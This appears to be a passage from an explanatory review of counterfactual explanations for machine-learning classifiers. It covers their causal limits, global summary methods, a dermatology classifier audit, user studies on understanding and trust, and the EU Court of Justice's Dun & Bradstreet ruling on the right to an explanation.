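A large change does not mean that a feature is important. At the invented lender from earlier, which requires 45 points, an applicant with 30 points needs a raise of £15,000, and one with 44 points needs only £1,000. Income has the same weight for both, and the raises differ only because the first applicant is further from the threshold.

The relative sizes of two changes within one counterfactual can also mislead. Under the rule 2*a* + *b*, the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance raised *a* by 1.2 and *b* by 0.6. The change in *a* was twice as large as the change in *b*, but it added four times as much to the score (2.4 points compared with 0.6).

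A rule inferred from one case can also fail for the next. The invented lender would accept the first applicant at an income of £45,000. An applicant with the same job history but two more loans would need £57,000, because each extra loan lowers the score by six points.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that a counterfactual always becomes a general statement if we add the features that stayed the same. In their example, a friend's liking for skiing rules out the cinema only on a freezing day, so the general statement is that freezing weather and a liking for skiing together always rule it out. With only two features, this statement describes a single case. To get a useful rule, we have to know which conditions we can drop or relax. One counterfactual would not have told us that the invented lender accepts everyone with an income of at least £45,000, at least two years in the job and at most one loan.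 We know this from the lender's formula.

A counterfactual also does not reveal how the model computes its output. If the lender replaced its formula with a table that stored the same answer for every possible input, every counterfactual would stay the same.

### Whether counterfactuals identify causes

Philosophers disagree about whether people can learn what caused a decision from this kind of dependence alone. Here the causes are the entries in the classifier's input, and the effect is its output. In one argument, counterfactual explanations are tested against Woodward's definition of a direct cause. *X* is a direct cause of *Y*, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on *X* would change *Y* while all the other variables in the set stay fixed.

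According to this argument, every valid counterfactual gives some causal information. If it changes only income, then income is a cause of the decision. If it changes both income and debt, we can treat the pair as a single variable. Intervening on that variable changes the decision, so income and debt are at least parts of a cause.

A counterfactual explanation may omit some causes of a decision. Suppose either a higher income or a different entry for race would reverse a loan refusal. If the income change is smaller under the chosen distance measure, the applicant hears only about income. A dishonest lender could design a measure under which changes of race are always larger. To decide whether to contest the refusal, the applicant needs a complete list of causes, including cases in which race matters only in combination with something else.

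The proposed remedy is to give people two lists. The first would contain every cause, alone or in combination, with a guarantee that the list is complete. The second would contain counterfactuals chosen because the person could act on them. The list of causes could be very long, so people would search it as a database.

One objection is that grouping features lets irrelevant ones count as part of a cause. In the example at the start of this section, changing income and postcode together changes the decision, so postcode would qualify even though it is irrelevant. Halpern's definition avoids this by requiring the group to be minimal. The complete list then consists of the minimal counterfactual sets.

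The remedy can also require a lot of computation, because twenty features form more than a million groups and each group can take many combinations of values. The argument doesn't establish whether anyone could check them all. Ignatiev and colleagues computed complete lists for some classifiers built from decision trees, so the remedy is feasible for at least some models. Buijsman would probably still find such a list incomplete, because he holds that an explanation needs a generalisation, and a list of causes doesn't show how the output varies with them.

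### From single cases to groups and whole models

One way to learn more about a model is to look for a change that works for many people. Suppose three applicants are £5,000, £15,000 and £25,000 short of the income a lender requires. A raise of £15,000 works for two of them. A raise of £25,000 works for all three, but is five times what the first applicant needs. An explanation that gives only a direction, "earn more", and lets the amount vary works for all three without exceeding what each one needs.

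Furman and colleagues compared such methods. AReS looks for one fixed change for the whole population, and on the Adult income data that change was valid for only 17% of people. GLOBE-CE finds a shared direction but lets the size of the change vary, and its changes were valid for all or nearly all people. GLANCE, which can give each subgroup its own change, did similarly well.

Furman and colleagues credit the subgroups for GLANCE's success. However, GLANCE was also valid for nearly everyone when they treated the whole population as one group, so most of its advantage over AReS probably comes from letting the amount of change vary. Subgroups also have a drawback, since a change that suits the centre of a group can move people at its edge into regions with few real cases. T-CREx, another subgroup method, found closer and more plausible counterfactuals than GLANCE, but very rarely succeeded.

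A global counterfactual is informative about the model only if its changes are small as well as valid across the population. For a lender that looks at income, "earn a million pounds more" would work for every applicant but would give almost no information about where the threshold is.

A summary can also be built from individual counterfactuals, as *GCFX* (2026) does for classifiers of graphs, which are networks of points and links. It builds a list by repeatedly adding the counterfactual that covers the most cases not yet covered, until the list reaches a chosen length. Suppose that, out of ten cases, counterfactual A covers cases 1 to 6, B covers 4 to 8, and C covers 7 to 10. The program picks A first and then C, because C adds four new cases and B adds only two. A and C together cover all ten cases, but the summary leaves out B, which might have revealed a different weakness of the model.

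*DISCOVER* (2026) works with distributional counterfactuals, looking for the smallest change to a whole population that would give the model's outputs a target distribution. If a lender accepts three of ten applicants and the target is five, the smallest total change raises the incomes of the two rejected applicants closest to the threshold. If they are £1,000 and £2,000 short, the total is £3,000. This is correct for the population but doesn't help an applicant who is £15,000 short.

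None of these summaries proves that a rule has no exceptions. Amgoud and Cooper show that this is hard to prove even when the classifier is a known logical formula with yes-or-no features. Checking that a change works for one case takes time proportional to the number of features, but checking that certain values rule out a class in every case is co-NP-complete, so it can become impractically slow. Sampling is a faster alternative. If a rule holds in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of cases from the same population.

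### An audit of skin-cancer classifiers

Images pose an extra problem because the features that matter have no names, so a person has to look at many altered images and say what changed. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this for five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps, and the others were academic or competition-style models. The study is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and its journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

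The audit worked as follows:

1. *Train the generators.* DeGrave and colleagues trained ten, one for each classifier on each of two datasets. One dataset had ordinary clinical photographs, and the other had dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument. The training encouraged a generator to change an attribute only if this moved the classifier's output in the desired direction.
2. *Make pairs.* From each original, the generator made one version that the classifier considered benign and one that it considered malignant. Comparing these two with each other, and not with the original, removes any change that the generator makes to every image.
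3. *Screen them.* The researchers discarded pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold, and pairs in which dermatologists saw artefacts.
4. *Describe the differences.* Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier or class each image came from. They said which image looked more like melanoma and listed the differences in their own words.
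5. *Count.* Over thousands of images, the researchers recorded how often each attribute differed. They linked an attribute to one class if it was stronger in that class's images at least twice as often as in the other's.

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, and it was usually associated with a prediction of "malignant", as it is for dermatologists. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had not been trained on. The classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, brown spots and pinkness. In one case, the Scanoma app labelled a harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves.

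In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference overall, and it was consistently associated with "malignant" predictions. It was most prominent for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The generated images cannot show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting, because a generator may change both together. DeGrave and colleagues consider either possibility worrying, partly because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

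They then tested one finding without a generator, since an ordinary colour adjustment can make a photograph pinker without changing anything else. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, which matched the generated pairs. This is strong evidence that colour balance affects these classifiers. They did not test most of the other attributes this way, because no existing technique could reliably add or remove, for example, an irregular pigment pattern without changing the rest of the image.

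The colour test also shows that the frequency of a difference does not measure its effect. Pinkness differed most often in the pairs for the competition-style classifier, at 42%, but the colour shifts changed DeepDerm's output the most, by up to 0.17. DeGrave and colleagues explain that the frequency also depends on the dataset, the generator and how easily a dermatologist notices the change. Their method can miss patterns that people cannot see or describe.

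### Other ways to check an audit

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* checks its generated images with other classifiers. In one test, the classifier predicted microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, from images of bowel tumour tissue. As the generator made stronger changes to the images, the predictions of three independent classifiers also moved in the intended direction.

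This makes it unlikely that the changes only exploit a quirk of one network. But people often audit a classifier to find such quirks, and a shortcut that only the audited classifier uses would fail this check, while one that all the classifiers learned from the same data could pass it. The colour test by DeGrave and colleagues avoids both problems because it changes a known property and runs the audited classifier itself.

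Baia and Cavallaro used random noise as a control for DeX, their method for finding counterfactuals for privacy classifiers. DeX found valid counterfactuals for 99% of the correctly classified private photographs in the PrivacyAlert dataset and 92% of those in the VISPR dataset. For comparison, they made 200 random changes to the numbers that represent each photograph. At least one of these changes switched the label to "public" with a confidence of 0.5 or more for 22% of the PrivacyAlert photographs and 46% of the VISPR ones. When the minimum confidence was raised to 0.7, the shares fell to 3% and 26%.

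The comparison is reasonable because DeX also makes many attempts. It removes up to three elements at a time, so it can try 175 combinations on a photograph with ten elements. A change of class is therefore weak evidence that the removed elements mattered, especially for VISPR, unless the new label has high confidence. For this reason, Baia and Cavallaro favour high-confidence results.

They then grouped the explanations by topic to see what the classifiers had learned from each dataset. For PrivacyAlert, most explanations concerned nudity and intimate moments. For VISPR, they also covered documents, cars and personal belongings such as smartphones. This suggests that a classifier trained on PrivacyAlert might fail to flag a photograph of a passport as private. Running it on such photographs would test this.

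The topics can include only elements that DeX has extracted from its description of an image. Its description of a picture of six people around a table mentioned the people, but the list of elements extracted from that description contained only things like "dining table", "cups" and "backpacks". Baia and Cavallaro suspect that the mere presence of people can be enough for the label "private". DeX could not have shown this with that photograph, because "people" was not among the elements it could remove.

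## What people learn from counterfactual explanations

Someone who understands how a classifier treats a photograph should be able to predict what it will do when part of the photograph is hidden. Shitole and colleagues tested this ability in 100 people, using their structured attention graphs, which show several regions of an image that are each sufficient for the classification. In the main experiment, 60 engineering students compared two versions of each of ten photographs, with different parts hidden, and picked the one they thought the network would assign to the original class with more confidence. They answered first without an explanation and then with one. One group saw the graphs, and the other two saw heatmaps from the attribution methods Grad-CAM and I-GOS, respectively.

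The students averaged 8.6 correct answers out of ten with the graph, compared with 5.3 and 5.4 with the heatmaps and five expected from guessing. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021), a later overview of the project, reports accuracy of 57% without an explanation and 86% with the graph. The heatmaps made no significant difference, though scores fell slightly with them, perhaps because a single heatmap draws attention to one region when the network could have used several. Students with the graph were also less confident when they were wrong, while those with heatmaps were about equally confident whether right or wrong.

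However, the students could look at the graph while they answered, and clicking on an option highlighted the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. Shitole and colleagues tested reduced versions on the other 40 people, and scores dropped significantly without the highlighting or without the graph's lower levels. Li reports that an earlier design failed to improve people's answers, although they took 140% longer than with no explanation. The experiment therefore shows that people can look up useful information about a photograph in a well-designed graph, but not that they could predict the network's behaviour on a new photograph.

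### Predicting new cases

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) removed the explanations before the final test. Their 127 participants had to predict whether a simulated app would judge people to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units of alcohol, body weight, length of the drinking session, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty.

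In the training phase, participants guessed the app's answer for 40 drinkers and saw the correct answer after each guess. One group also got a counterfactual, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another group got a cause, such as that John was over the limit because he drank four units. A control group got only the correct answer. Everyone then predicted the app's answer for 40 new drinkers, with no feedback or explanations. The table shows average accuracy over both phases.

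| Group | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 63.6% |
| Causes | 61.4% |
| Answer only | 59.0% |

Half of the drinkers were over the limit, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group, but gave only about two more correct answers in 40. The group given causal explanations did not differ significantly from either.

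The type of feature mattered more, since accuracy improved between the two phases for gender and stomach fullness but not for the three features with a continuous range of values. This happened in all groups, so the explanations did not cause it. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of possible values may explain this, as the materials included 60 different durations and 36 weights but only two genders. A counterfactual about weight also gives the boundary for only one drinker.

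In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) found no significant benefit from ordinary counterfactuals. Their 236 participants worked with a random forest that estimated house prices from ten features, so it output a number rather than a class. Participants got either no explanation, SHAP scores, an ordinary counterfactual, or a counterfactual with a range for each feature. The counterfactuals described a house that the model would value at 50,000 less. For example, an ordinary counterfactual might give a living area of 90 square metres, while one with ranges might give 85 to 95.

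For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's estimate and the explanation, then estimated the true price. Only the group with ranges did significantly better than the group with no explanation. For the next 20 houses, participants had to predict the model's estimate before they saw it, which is a more direct test of whether they understood the model. No group did better than any other on this task. Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between ranges and single counterfactuals, although they describe ranges as clearly superior.

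### Finding the features a classifier uses

An auditor may care more about which features a classifier relies on than about predicting single decisions. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether counterfactual images help people identify these features. The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, which differ in leg position. In the training images, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also related to its class, and the network learned to use both. Changing the background or the animal's posture had no consistent effect on the network's output.

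Each participant saw 50 images. One group saw rows of images in which an animal gradually changed from one class to the other. A second group saw ordinary pictures sorted into five columns by the network's output. A third saw pictures with highlighted regions that represented "concepts", patterns that a program had extracted from the network's internal activity. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. Sixt and colleagues collected 240 responses and analysed 192, excluding people who had copied their answers or badly misunderstood the task. The table shows how many gave the right answer.

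| Attribute | Relevant? | Counterfactual images | Sorted pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 100% | 86% | 46% |
| Colour | yes | 82% | 59% | 32% |
| Block shape | yes | 90% | 93% | 32% |
| Background | no | 79% | 96% | 19% |
| Posture | no | 71% | 70% | 32% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Average accuracy did not differ significantly between counterfactual images and sorted pictures. People can therefore do nearly as well by looking at a classifier's inputs and outputs, without any explanation method. Counterfactual images did help significantly with leg position and colour. Colour was hard to identify because both kinds of animal came in every colour, and only the proportions differed. Many participants expected a relevant feature to fit every picture, and most of them missed the colour bias.

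People were significantly worse at judging the relevance of the background with the counterfactual images. In these images, the background changed slightly along with the animal, by 0.045 on average compared with 0.662 for the legs. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. They had some reason to think so, since changing only the background switched the network's prediction in 2.6% of cases, not much less than the 3.9% for block shape. Sixt and colleagues counted the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction.

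### Satisfaction, trust and reliance

People can like an explanation more without learning more from it. Warren and colleagues' participants also rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app. The group given counterfactuals had average totals of 27.8 for satisfaction and 26.2 for trust. The group given causes averaged 22.8 and 20.2, although it predicted the app's output about equally well. The control group's ratings were in between, at 25.9 and 23.1, and did not differ significantly from either group's. So people preferred counterfactuals to causes, but not clearly to no explanation.

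Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a simulated blood-sugar app. People who were given contrastive rules thought they understood the app better than people without explanations did, but they were no better at predicting its behavior. They also tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. Li reports a similar pattern in several of his group's studies, where simple heatmaps raised people's trust in a network but did not help them predict its output, and sometimes made their predictions worse.

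Röber and colleagues measured trust by having participants decide, for each house in the last 30 trials, whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the model. Better estimates increased their chance of winning a gift card. Participants who had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation, but only when all ten features were visible. With three features hidden, every group chose the model most of the time.

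Relying on the model was generally sensible here, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. But everyone used the same model, so the experiment cannot show whether ranges would also lead people to rely on a bad one.

### Do people want the smallest change?

Most search programs look for the smallest change, but the person who has to make the change may prefer a different one. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, gave 20 people 20 invented loan refusals, each with two ways to get the loan. One required the smaller total change when each feature's change was divided by that feature's range. The other required the smaller total change after the researchers weighted the features by how hard they thought each was to change.

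Participants chose the smaller unweighted change in about 64% of cases. Their comments showed that they disagreed with the researchers' weights and with one another. One person would rather move from the private sector to a government job than ask for a smaller loan. Some chose an option only because the other required an implausibly large change. The 64% figure therefore doesn't show that participants thought all features were equally easy to change.

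Choudhury and colleagues then ran a two-day study with 41 people. They estimated each person's weights from choices between pairs of options, and considered how large a change to each feature that person would accept. A model that combined the weights with these limits predicted 84% of people's preferences.

Suppose an applicant can either raise her income by 0.2 of its range or reduce the loan by 0.3 of its range. Raising her income is the smaller change. If she finds income three times as hard to change as the loan, the weighted distances are 0.6 and 0.3, so she should prefer the smaller loan. But if she cannot accept a loan reduction of more than 0.25, raising her income is the only option left. These results support the argument by Barocas and colleagues that a scale taken from the training data does not measure the burden on a particular person. But the results come from imagined applications,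 and people might choose differently if they had to carry out the change.

The ratings in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* are harder to interpret. For mushrooms, the correlations between changes and ratings were negative, and the paper concludes that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, they were mostly positive, and it concludes that people preferred more comprehensive explanations. But on the rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", so a negative correlation would mean that people preferred larger changes. The paper's conclusions are right only if the researchers reversed the scale first, which the paper does not mention. Either way, people's preferences seem to have differed between the two topics.

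People may still learn best from the smallest change. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) had 100 people play a game in which they fed aliens combinations of five plants. A decision tree determined how fast the group of aliens grew. It was trained on data in which plant 2 increased growth only when combined with one or two units of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5. After every two rounds, players saw which choices would have given a better result. Half of them saw the closest counterfactual, while the others saw one from the training data, which the researchers considered more plausible.

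Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible counterfactuals to teach people more, but players learned more from the closest ones. The two groups did not differ in how they rated the experience. Kuhl and colleagues suggest one possible reason, that people find an alternative more plausible the more it resembles what they actually did. A small change also leaves more of the player's choice intact, which may make it easier to see which plant mattered. Plausibility could matter more with loans, because people would notice an impossible value, whereas players have no prior knowledge of what aliens eat.

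### Mistaking the model for the world

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people mistake the features a classifier uses for causes of what it predicts. In their first experiment, 93 people advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend that he change each of nine features, including his education, whether he had an office plant and whether he rented a penthouse.

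A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used these features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also got a counterfactual for every feature, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

The people given counterfactuals recommended the changes significantly more strongly than the other two groups, which did not differ from each other. But they were no more likely than the group that knew only the prediction to expect people with these features to earn more. The counterfactuals seem to have changed their beliefs about what would raise Tom's salary, not about how well each feature predicts it. In a second experiment, Tešić and Hahn reduced this effect by pointing out that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes.

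This mistake is most likely to matter when a classifier predicts something it doesn't control. Buying a plant to raise his predicted salary would not raise Tom's actual salary. But if a lender uses a classifier to decide who gets a loan, changing a feature the classifier relies on can get someone the loan.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

People in the European Union have a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice set out what this involves in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The agency told her it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

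Her claim relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation. When a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, this article entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the Court, this means an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, so that she can contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The company must provide an explanation however complex its system is.

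Paragraph 62 of the judgment comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation. For profiling like that in the case, the Court wrote that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" information sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it shows how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. The Court therefore allows national courts to accept such an explanation but does not require companies to give one, and "inter alia" leaves room for other kinds of explanation.

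The Court did not specify whether the variation should be the smallest possible, how to measure its size, or whether the person must be able to bring it about. One counterfactual might be enough, or the company might have to describe how the result changes as each entry varies, which would be closer to the general relation that Woodward demands. A single counterfactual about income would leave out the other data the company used, so it might not meet the Court's requirement that she understand which data these were. The experiments above do not settle what would be enough either, because none tested whether people could use an explanation to contest a decision about themselves.

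The woman's right to check whether her data are correct comes from a different part of Article 15. The company cannot offer her a counterfactual in place of access to the data.

Companies also cannot refuse an explanation just by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. They must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access in such cases. A lender that gives out few counterfactuals to protect its model may have to justify that limit to an authority or a court, but the judgment sets no minimum number.
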